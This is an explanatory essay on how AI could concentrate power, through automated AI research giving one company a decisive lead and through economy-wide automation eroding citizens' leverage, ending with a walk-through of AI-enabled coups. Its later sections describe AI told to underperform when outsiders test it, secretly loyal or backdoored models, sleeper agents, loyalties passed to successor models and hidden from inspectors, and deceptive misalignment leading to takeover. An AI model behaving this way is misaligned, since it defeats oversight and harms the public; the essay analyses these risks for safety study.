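# Concentration of Power Through Automated AI Research and Through Economy-Wide Automation

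## Two ways AI could concentrate power

Power concentration is a shift that lets fewer people decide important matters over the resistance of others. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause this in two ways. On the research route, a few people control AI systems that do AI research, gain far stronger AI than anyone else, and use that lead to dominate a state. On the diffusion route, AI replaces human work across the economy until governments and employers have little need for most citizens, and therefore little reason to listen to them.

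Both lines of thought took their present form between January and April 2025. In January, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well mainly because they cannot run without them, and that AI could end this dependence gradually, without a sudden seizure of control. In mid-April, the research organisation Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which examined how a small group, or even one person, could take over a state once AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers. The same month, Drago and Laine (2025) compared a highly automated economy in *The Intelligence Curse* to a country that lives on oil, whose rulers can neglect the population. They wrote mostly about labour, but they thought the loss of power could be gradual or sudden, and they referred readers to both other works.

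### The basic terms

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. They borrow the idea from the sociologist Max Weber. The definition covers money, armies, public office, and control over what people know and believe.

Concentration is then a matter of degree, and power is already unevenly distributed. According to *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Yet no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1% of it. Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for a situation well beyond this, in which a small group uses AI to gain power, severely disempowers a majority of people, and entrenches itself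 so firmly that nobody can contest or reverse the arrangement. Such entrenchment is unfamiliar because dictators have died, lost wars or fallen out with their generals, and the worry is that AI could weaken some of these limits on their rule.

Automated AI research means AI systems doing most or all of the work of designing, training and testing new AI systems. AI already does part of this work. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said that Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). But research also involves deciding which experiments are worth the computing time and judging what the results mean, so the share of code written by AI doesn't by itself measure how much of the whole job AI now does.

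Diffusion, the spread of AI use through the economy, can lag far behind what AI is able to do. Drago and Laine list some of the causes: regulation, sceptical managers and investors, high costs, union pressure, and the absence of competitors who have already automated. How long these will delay adoption is disputed. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, though he suspected that AI capable of most or all jobs would exist in much less than five. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei can closely observe how customers adopt AI, but he also has a product to sell. He accepts that adoption will take years in some businesses, but thinks this will only postpone the disruption.

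Labor leverage is the influence people have because others need their work, taxes or military service and they can withhold these. Workers whom the law forbids to strike therefore have less leverage than their usefulness would suggest. Drago and Laine's example of strong leverage is Silicon Valley, where technology companies have offered their staff free meals from a celebrated chef and done their laundry, because a programmer who felt neglected could move to a competitor. They add in a footnote that this held at least until AI became good at programming.

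Citizens whose jobs disappear keep the right to vote, and one of the main disagreements about the diffusion route is whether their votes would still count for as much. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the explicit ways people steer institutions, such as voting and choosing what to buy, from the implicit influence people have because institutions depend on human work and thought. They suspect that the implicit influence may be stronger, and they add that people find it hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

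### Why rulers have needed other people

Large undertakings take many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak, and 80,000 Hours puts Amazon's workforce at 1.5 million. Whoever directs such an undertaking has to keep paying, persuading or frightening everyone in it. The same is true of governing a country. Forethought observes that even dictators rely on military personnel, on civil servants to carry out decisions, and on a broad workforce for the economy that pays for both.

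People who do the work can also stop doing it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that an illegitimate seizure of power has always required "many hands", because soldiers had to follow the orders, officials had to implement the policies, and citizens had to comply. When enough of them refused, the attempt became difficult or impossible. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this works in the security forces. The army may overthrow a government that harms the part of the population its soldiers come from, or stand aside while somebody else does. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse particular orders. Tax collection also depends on most people paying without being forced.

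The political theorist Hannah Arendt held much the same view decades before anyone wrote about AI coups. Jurgens (2015), in *When Power Runs Riot*, quotes her argument in "On Violence" that weapons are useless to a ruler once people stop obeying commands, and that obedience ultimately depends on opinion and on how many people share it. She saw a possible exception, which the Hannah Arendt Center describes in *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013). She worried that "robot soldiers" would let a tyrant use almost unlimited violence without anyone's consent or political support. The Center conceded that people must still build, program and maintain such machines, so a tyrant would still depend on others. Automated AI research could reduce that dependence, since programming is the part AI would take over first.

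AI could make either of two groups dispensable to those in power. Stead and Hobbs describe the first, an inner circle of military leaders, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could mount a challenge or a coup. In a company, the board and senior executives play the same part. A ruler who no longer needs this inner circle can act on his will directly. The second group is the general population, whose members have kept a stake in the system through their labor, spending, military service and cooperation with government. If the ruling class no longer needs them, it can neglect their interests.

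The shared premise is that using power has required other people's cooperation, and their ability to withhold it has made some uses of power harder and others impossible. But people do not reliably refuse. Dictatorships have lasted for decades with millions of people cooperating, some from conviction and many from fear. Plotters also don't need everyone's cooperation. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for some coups, provided that they could keep the remaining forces from intervening.

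### Both routes in an imaginary country

Veldland is an invented democracy with ten million inhabitants and half a dozen AI companies. One company automates its research before the others do. Its AI designs better AI, which designs better AI in turn, and within about a year no rival comes close. The chief executive and four colleagues decide what the systems work on. They have let most of the research staff go, so few engineers remain who could object or talk to a newspaper. The army and the ministries buy the company's systems because nothing else is as good, and nobody outside the company can check them properly. When the five move against the elected government, the army's drones and the ministries' networks follow their orders instead of the law. The five now hold power, and they no longer need researchers to build their AI, soldiers to fight for them or officials to run the country.

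Now suppose that no AI company in Veldland ever pulls ahead. All six sell AI of about the same quality, and employers buy it because their competitors do. Firms first stop hiring beginners, then stop replacing people who retire, then start replacing managers. After fifteen years, wages are a small share of national income, and the government depends on taxes from the AI companies and a few dozen heavily automated firms. A general strike halts very little. Elections take place on schedule, but ministers put the budget at risk if they offend the large firms and lose no measurable revenue if they close schools. Power shifts gradually, without anyone planning a coup, to the owners of the automated firms and the officials who deal with them. These owners and officials no longer need citizens' labor, income tax or military service.

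Either scenario could stop partway. Rival companies might catch up quickly with the one that automated first, or an army might insist on buying from several suppliers. Voters might also tax the automated firms heavily while they still have the influence to do so. 80,000 Hours, which ranks power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, concedes that runaway AI progress may never start or may soon fizzle out, and that competition could give ordinary people ever better models and even out differences between them. Critics have focused on the gradual scenario. *Gradual Disempowerment* prompted a small literature of such scenarios, and *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects that they all assume, sometimes without saying so, that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. The objection is partly right, since a long pause in AI progress would leave Veldland's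 workers with much of their leverage.

### How this differs from an AI takeover

In both stories, the AI does what it is told. Most writing about AI catastrophe concerns a different danger, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and take control from humans altogether. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system reliably does what those who direct it intend. An AI takeover requires misaligned AI, whereas the five executives in Veldland and the firms that replace their staff need aligned AI.

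Forethought says that the danger of a coup exists whether or not alignment succeeds. If alignment succeeds, developers can align AI either to the public good or to one person. If it visibly fails, would-be coup leaders are less likely to trust the AI to help them. If AI systems are misaligned but hide it, a coup that relied on them might succeed for a while, until the systems took power from the people who had used them. A human seizure of power could therefore turn into an AI takeover, though it does not have to. Citizens would already have lost their say by then, so the change may not matter to them.

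Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, because each system in an automated economy can do what its owner asked while the economy as a whole drifts away from what most people want. They also fear that much of the power could eventually pass to AI systems rather than to any group of humans, because the work would become too fast and complex for anyone to oversee. The diffusion route concerns the earlier stage, when everyone else has lost influence over the owners and officials who still direct the AI.

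Amodei similarly treats disempowerment by AI, by a government that uses force, and through lost economic leverage as separate problems. On the last, he writes that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the whole population. Solving one of these problems may leave the others untouched. For example, even if an AI company made its models perfectly reliable, five people at the company could still take over a country.

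Proposed remedies also depend on the route. Forethought had a small group of plotters in mind when it proposed rules against helping with coups, audits of AI systems and wider sharing of the strongest models. Drago and Laine, thinking of people who had lost their jobs, wanted technology that keeps human work valuable and institutions that answer more closely to citizens. A measure that helps on one route may be useless or harmful on the other. Sharing the best models with many companies would shrink the lead of whoever automated research first, but it would also give more employers a replacement for human staff sooner. Three kinds of safeguard therefore need to be assessed on each route: checks on AI companies, shared access to advanced AI, and protection of citizens' income and bargaining power.

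## How automated research could put one company far ahead

Concentration of power through automated AI research begins when one company gets so far ahead that no rival, regulator or customer can match its AI. One AI company is often a few months ahead of the others, but such leads have rarely mattered for long. They would matter more if AI did the research, because the leading company could make what would ordinarily be years of progress before its rivals caught up to where it started.

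### From a lead in time to a gap in capability

A lead is a length of time. If a company leads by four months, its closest rival now has AI as good as the company's own AI of four months ago. The capability gap is the difference between the two developers' AI, measured in months or years of progress at the ordinary pace. It equals all the progress the leader has made over the length of its lead, so it can be worked out by adding up the leader's rate of progress over that time:

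G(t) = ∫ r(s) ds, from s = t − L to s = t

Here L is the lead, r(s) is the leader's rate of progress at time s as a multiple of the ordinary pace, and G(t) is the gap at time t. If the rate is constant, the gap is the rate multiplied by the lead, so a four-month lead at the ordinary pace gives a four-month gap.

Now suppose the leader automates its research, progresses at nine times the ordinary pace for four months, and then returns to the ordinary pace. Its rival does the same four months later. The table shows both developers' progress, measured in months of research at the ordinary pace, relative to where the leader was when its speedup began.

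| Months since the leader's burst began | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | 18 | −2 | 20 |
| 4 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| 6 | 38 | 18 | 20 |
| 8 | 40 | 36 | 4 |

The gap grows from four months to three years, then shrinks back to four months as the leader slows down and the rival has its own burst of progress. An initial lead of one month would never grow beyond nine months, while an initial lead of a year would grow to 44 months and stay there for eight months because the rival's burst would not have started yet.

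The leader's advantage is therefore temporary unless it can stop the rival from catching up. In its report on coups, Forethought suggests that the leader could buy up more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors in the name of national security, or use its AI to sabotage their training runs. A government that merged all development into one project could create a lead of many years. The formula assumes that the rival repeats the leader's path after a fixed delay, so it leaves out both these tactics and imitation, which could let the rival catch up much sooner.

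The numbers in the example are based on an estimate by Tom Davidson, one of the coup report's authors. He put the chance at 40% that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research completely. About three years separated the releases of GPT-2, an early language model, and ChatGPT. More or better chips would speed up progress further. But the 40% assumes that AI already does all the research, and it describes only the leader's progress. A three-year lead is less likely, because the closest rival might be only a few weeks behind.

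Davidson and Tom Houlden later estimated the speeds in more detail in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They gave about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Rivals would fall much less far behind in the slower case. If three years of progress took a full year, a four-month lead would equal one year of progress at the earlier pace.

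### Three feedback loops

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and he called the rapid progress that would result an intelligence explosion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops that could drive one. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods used to build the next AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and make more chips.

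The software loop has the shortest delays. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and improving an existing one takes much less. New chip technology takes many months to reach factories and fill data centres, and a new factory takes years to build. AI will probably also take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip engineers work at other companies, and much of their knowledge is unwritten and passes from master to apprentice.

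Even a fast loop of AI improving AI can slow down, because each improvement usually takes more work to find than the one before. Whether it does depends on how much extra output more research produces. If doubling the research input more than doubles the output, the next doubling comes sooner than the last and progress accelerates. If it less than doubles the output, progress jumps when AI first replaces the human researchers and then slows. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of cognitive input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

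The two ends of this range lead to very different outcomes. In the simplest model, the AI workforce grows in step with software efficiency and nothing else changes. At 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before. At 0.4, each takes nearly three times as long, so the explosion ends almost as soon as it starts. Davidson and colleagues accordingly give the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, software and chip technology together about 75%, and all three loops about 90%, setting aside regulation, war and other human obstacles.

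The total size of the burst also matters. AI developers' effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a thousandfold gain equals three years of ordinary progress. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, a rapid software explosion slows after roughly that gain. In another, software improves at least a millionfold within months, which equals at least six years of ordinary progress. They think physical limits might allow software to improve about a trillionfold, though they are very uncertain.

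The software loop would concentrate power more than the other two loops. It needs only existing algorithms and chips, and a single company can own enough of both. The company would need no new suppliers during the burst of progress, which may end before anyone outside notices it. This is most likely to happen in the United States, which has most of the AI chips and leading developers.

If chips also have to improve, the leading company depends on the firms that make chips and chipmaking machines. These firms are spread over Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and any of them could slow the leader by refusing to cooperate. Expanding chip production also requires mining, construction and energy, which gives more influence to countries that can build quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect an explosion that includes chip production to spread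 power most widely. Building factories would also take years, which would give rivals time to respond. But power would spread among companies and governments, and ordinary citizens might gain none of it. This kind of explosion replaces miners, builders and factory workers as well as researchers, so workers could lose bargaining power even in countries that become stronger.

### Computing power as a brake

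The main technical objection to a software explosion is that research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. An AI company that acquired a million automated researchers overnight would have no more chips than before, and would have to divide them between running the researchers and testing their ideas. More researchers will keep speeding up progress if thinking can replace experiments, but if each idea needs a large test, they will soon be waiting for chips.

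Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the basic version, researchers and computing power are good substitutes for each other, so a software explosion remains possible. In the version that accounts for frontier experiments growing along with the models, the two are complements, and a shortage of computing power would stop the explosion. The result depends on how large an experiment has to be to be useful, which can't be determined from data on these four companies.

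A related objection is that some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, of a design that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If such algorithms are common, past software progress may have depended more on growing computing power than it seems, and software research would yield less if computing power stopped growing. Davidson accepts the point but expects the effect to be small, because he guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months and that training runs grow too little in that time to distort the figures much. He asks the companies to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

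### How fast research was moving in late 2026

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that the company had made as much progress on these tests in one year as in the previous two.

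METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, to measure how fast Anthropic's models are improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than others are.

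For the research route, the cause of the acceleration matters as much as its size. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that it soon might.

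At twice the ordinary pace, a four-month lead equals eight months of ordinary progress. At three times the pace, which METR said would not surprise it, the same lead equals a year. Both are much smaller than the three-year gap in the example. But people still did much of the important work when the pace doubled, and the example assumes that AI does all of it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the researchers themselves must have sped up far more than twofold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She reasons that progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms. If each used to supply half of it and only algorithmic progress speeds up, it must become three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two count equally and computing power for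 experiments stays fixed, labor must rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so a threefold gain takes nine times the labor. She allows for some uncertainty and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and arrives at roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

Both sides can find support in those figures. They suggest that AI has already transformed the work of individual researchers, but also that ten times as much labor only doubles progress, the kind of small gain that believers in compute bottlenecks expect. Davidson's view in *Updates from METR report* (2026) is that the findings count against the most extreme bottleneck view, on which extra labor barely helps unless computing power grows faster too. They do not test the view he finds more plausible, that computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace. If the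 cap were four times today's pace, a four-month lead would be worth at most sixteen months of progress at today's pace.

Outsiders can check little of this evidence, which is a serious weakness. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of what the evaluators had found most informative. METR reported no obvious bottleneck for the next twelve months, but its analysis of several specific bottlenecks was removed. The published scores also cover tasks that a computer can grade, and success at these may not carry over to the messier work of choosing research directions. METR took no payment, but it relies on AI companies for access and acknowledged that criticising the redactions could reduce that access.

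Five days after the assessment, Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. According to Cotra, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be automated research instead of faster growth in computing power. As Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, but called this judgment uncertain.

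The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is a forecast about the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold.

A leader might also choose to hold back. In September, while METR was still working inside his company, Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later proposed that developers adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. If the leader kept to the ordinary pace, a three-month lead would put it only three months of ordinary progress ahead of its rivals. But a company that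 suspects its rivals of secretly speeding up has a strong reason to do the same.

### Whether rivals can keep up

Even a very fast leader gains little if rivals can copy it quickly. The dispute is partly about whether AI is a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. Forethought thinks frontier AI has many of the features of a natural monopoly, including the enormous cost of developing a model and the low cost of serving another customer. It expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers. Goldstein and Salib reject the comparison in *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2025).

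Some of the best evidence that latecomers could catch up is in Forethought's own footnotes. The cost of a frontier model has risen about 2.5 times a year, but the computing power needed to reach any given level of performance has fallen by two-thirds each year. So after two years, a latecomer needs about a ninth of the computing power the leader used to reach the same level. Forethought also cites figures showing that four groups trained near-frontier models up to 2020 and more than twenty have done so since. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, came close to the best models with relatively little computing power. Theft could also help latecomers, and higher profits could attract more of them.

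These facts make a lasting monopoly less likely in ordinary times. They are less reassuring about a burst, which might last a few months, because cheap replication usually comes one or two years after the original. Even if Goldstein and Salib are right about the industry, one company could still have enough time for a coup.

The measured lags are shorter than two years. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If those lags persisted while progress ran at double the ordinary pace, open-weight models would be six months of ordinary progress behind, and Chinese models fourteen. A ninefold burst would leave open-weight models more than two years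 of ordinary progress behind and Chinese models more than three, unless the followers found some way to share in the speedup.

When a company releases its best model, competitors can imitate it more easily because they can see what is possible, test the model, and train their own models on its answers. They learn much less if the company keeps the model to itself. The published lags compare only released models, so they understate how far behind outsiders are.

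Developers already use their models internally for months before releasing them. According to Forethought, Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had still not released it by April 2025. Faster progress multiplies the effect of this delay, just as it multiplies the effect of a lead. At the ordinary pace, three months of internal use puts a company's staff three months of progress ahead of its customers. At nine times that pace, it puts them ahead by 27 months' worth of ordinary progress. Safety testing can widen this gap, because the more dangerous a model seems, the longer a responsible company will withhold it.

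Keeping models unreleased can also hide how fast a company is progressing. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that its rate of progress had barely changed, apart from one jump. The internal models make the acceleration clear. A rival or government without access to them could therefore miss the start of a burst of progress and lose part of the short time it had to react.

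Computing power is a less reliable warning sign than many outsiders had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that as AI takes over more research on algorithms, progress could speed up even without much larger training runs (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He also said Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors.

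If algorithms matter this much, a lead can consist largely of secrets. Rivals with as many chips may be unable to match it, and regulators who count chips may not notice it. But secrets can leak, and many organisations could then afford to use them. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried that small, unmonitored computing clusters might soon be enough to build dangerous models. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more. The figures also cover only the training of finished models. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a rival that stole every algorithm might lack the chips to run as many automated researchers.

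Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI question how much a lead in research would be worth. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that research accounts for a modest share of past economic growth, and that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work across the economy. They also think that AI able to do a researcher's whole job could do many other jobs, so automation would be widespread by the time research was fully automated. On this view, a company can't get rich enough to dominate a country while using its AI only internally. It would have to sell its AI widely, and its customers and competitors would grow stronger too.

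This is a good argument about wealth. METR's findings weaken the part about timing, since AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic before it could do all of a researcher's work. The argument also doesn't show that a lead is harmless, because seizing power requires much less than the value of a whole economy. A company with a tiny share of national income might still be able to take over a state if its AI could break into military networks that nobody else's AI could defend.

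## How a few people could turn the company's lead into political control

If the leaders of a company with far better AI than anyone else tried to take control of a country, they would still face an army, courts, police and a public that never elected them. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power in which AI does work that once needed many human supporters. Forethought describes how one could happen. AI replaces the staff who could object, and access to the strongest models narrows to a few people. The AI systems in use, first at the company and later in the government and the army, obey those few, who then take power by force or through politics. None of them has to plan this from the start. Forethought thinks the most plausible plotters begin with much smaller aims than controlling a country, and some may believe they are preventing a catastrophe.

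### How coups work without AI

Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, mostly in countries that mixed democracy with autocracy. Mature democracies have rarely had even an attempted military coup. According to Forethought, this is because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a military coup succeeds when the armed forces come to believe it will. Hardly any soldiers want to fight other soldiers from their own country, so most join whichever side they think is winning. Plotters therefore capture the radio station, announce that the generals support them, and occupy important buildings to make the announcement believable. Sometimes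 they call the senior officers to a meeting and tell them that everyone present has already agreed. If nobody objects, each officer concludes that the others support the coup.

A very small force can carry out a coup. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Even if 90% of an army prefers the government, the other 10% can win as long as the majority don't know they are the majority and can't safely ask. Davidson told AXRP that the same could be true of automated forces. If 10% of military AI systems secretly followed the plotters and the other 90% did nothing whenever the constitutional position was unclear, the 10% would be enough. So building military AI to stay out of politics would not by itself prevent a coup.

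Winning over the army doesn't guarantee that a coup will last. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that handed power back because much of society was unhappy with its rule and stopped cooperating. He adds that a ruler with sufficiently powerful AI might be able to replace people who refused to cooperate.

In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office removes the checks on his power one at a time, for instance by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Mature democracies have resisted executive coups much less well than military ones. Venezuela was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. At one point opponents jailed its leader, but he got out, won another election and became an autocrat. Hungary and Poland have also lost some of their checks and balances.

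The historical record is only a rough guide to what AI would change. Military coups are rare in mature democracies partly because human soldiers would refuse to take part, so the low rate is weak evidence about the risk of a coup if AI replaced the soldiers. The record also covers generals and politicians, so it is almost no help in judging what the head of a technology company could do.

### Losing the staff who could object

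Today, a company's researchers know roughly what its models can do and what the company is training them for. Any of them could resign in protest, complain to a regulator or talk to a journalist. Forethought compares such protest to the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when two senior officials in the US Justice Department left their posts instead of dismissing the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. A third official obeyed, but by then the refusals had become a public scandal.

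If AI could do all the research, executives could let most of these people go for ordinary business reasons, since AI would be cheaper and faster. Forethought estimates that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of an AI that matches the human brain's efficiency per unit of computation. The range is so wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs. Each copy could work around the clock, almost five times as many hours a year as an employee. Even one million copies would therefore do the work of about five million people, a quarter of the world's research and development workforce.

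For this step to succeed, AI must be able to do the engineers' whole job, including the judgment, and METR's assessment suggests that it could not yet do so in late 2026. Until it can, the company has to keep engineers who understand what it is building, and any one of them could expose a plot. Mass dismissals would also attract attention, and the dismissed engineers would know what the company had done up to the day they left. The plotters' best chance is for AI to replace the engineers gradually and for ordinary business reasons, so that no single moment causes alarm.

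### Keeping the strongest models for a few people

When Forethought wrote its report in April 2025, many AI company employees could use versions of the latest models that had few safety restrictions. Forethought expects this access to narrow as models become more dangerous. If a model can design new weapons or break into well-defended networks, a company might withhold it from most of its own staff as well as from the public. A chief executive could still demand unrestricted and unmonitored access, citing productivity, and a head of state could do the same, citing national security. Restricting access is a sensible precaution against terrorists, but it could leave the strongest AI available only to the few people with the power to exempt themselves.

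Those who control the company's computing power can increase their advantage further, even over people with access to the same model, because many models give better answers when they use more computing power. On a difficult mathematics exam, for example, OpenAI's o1 model improved from about 20% to about 80% as OpenAI let it use more.

The group may also be able to hide how capable its models are. Forethought noted that no rule required companies to tell the public what their internal models could do, although several had voluntarily committed to sharing some of this information. If AI did all the research, a few executives could develop much better models without anyone else knowing. They could also instruct a model to perform badly when outsiders tested it.

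Exclusive access gives the group little power if others have AI that is nearly as good, because rival companies, ministries and newspapers could use it to find out what the group was doing and defend themselves. This step therefore depends on the size of the company's lead. It also requires the group's members to trust each other. A small group is less likely to leak the secret, but any member could gain a great deal by shutting out the rest.

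### Open loyalty to a leader

Forethought calls an AI system singularly loyal if it puts the wishes of one person or a small group first. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, because the public and the courts would want AI in government and the army to follow the law. But it describes several ways in which institutions could gradually end up with singularly loyal AI.

A company might train the AI systems that do its engineering to follow any legal instruction, and management might refuse staff requests for broader ethical limits because the limits would slow the work down. The AI would then carry out harmful orders that no law forbids, such as making the next generation of models favour the chief executive. An army that fears a war might hurriedly buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone deciding which takes priority. A popular president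 might order every ministry to use AI that prioritises his directives, and succeed despite resignations and bad press.

Even people with good intentions would struggle to say how a military AI should behave. Leaders have legitimate authority, and an army can't function if its AI systems question every order. But it's unclear what an AI should do if the president and the Supreme Court disagree about the law. It may lack the information about recent events it needs to judge, and someone could give it false information. Current military AI avoids this problem because it follows instructions and human operators are responsible for legality. If those operators are removed, only the AI itself could refuse an illegal order. Davidson pointed out on the AXRP podcast that American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution, whereas current law might allow military robots to be programmed to follow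 only the commander-in-chief.

This step would fail if a legislature, a court or the generals insisted on AI that puts the law above any person's orders. The generals have a reason to insist, since a president with obedient robots could do without them. Leaders may also hesitate because their successors would inherit the same robots. Forethought mentions George Washington, who declined to seek a third term, an example most later presidents followed. But an emergency can override such restraint, and armies would be most tempted to automate quickly during a war.

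### Secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. The system would do its official job well while secretly serving them. A backdoor is simpler, because it makes an AI misbehave only in a few situations that someone chose in advance. A secretly loyal AI would have to recognise that person or group's interests in situations nobody had foreseen, and act on them without being detected.

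There is limited evidence that developers could give an AI system a secret loyalty. Forethought cites experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they have a chance to act on them. But it says the deception developers could train into AI in 2025 was basic and easy to discover, and the training took a lot of technical work. It concludes that nobody could easily have put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system at that time without others noticing.

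Automated research could allow secret loyalties to spread, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. If the models that do a company's research are secretly loyal to its chief executive, they can build the same loyalty into their successors. The first generation is the hardest to compromise, since people or other AI systems may notice and object. After that, the AI systems that might have reported it are also loyal to the chief executive. Someone could compromise an AI years before its successor designs a weapon, and an army could then test that weapon thoroughly and find nothing wrong. A foreign government or a senior employee could try this too, but an executive who has already replaced his staff with obedient AI is in the best position to do it.

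It is unclear whether inspectors could catch such a system. They could observe its behaviour in a very large number of situations, study its internal workings, and examine the data and code that produced it. Forethought expects these methods to improve along with AI. The methods may still fail if the company's AI is far better than the inspectors' own, or if the company cites security or trade secrets to withhold what inspectors need to see. A rival with comparable AI and full access would have a much better chance of catching the system, and so would human staff who still followed the training closely.

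The plotter has a problem too, because he has to rely on an AI whose loyalty he can't fully test without revealing his plan. If he trained it to deceive everybody else, he can't be certain that it isn't deceiving him. Forethought notes that a secret loyalty closely resembles deceptive misalignment, in which an AI that nobody meant to corrupt hides its own goals from its developers.

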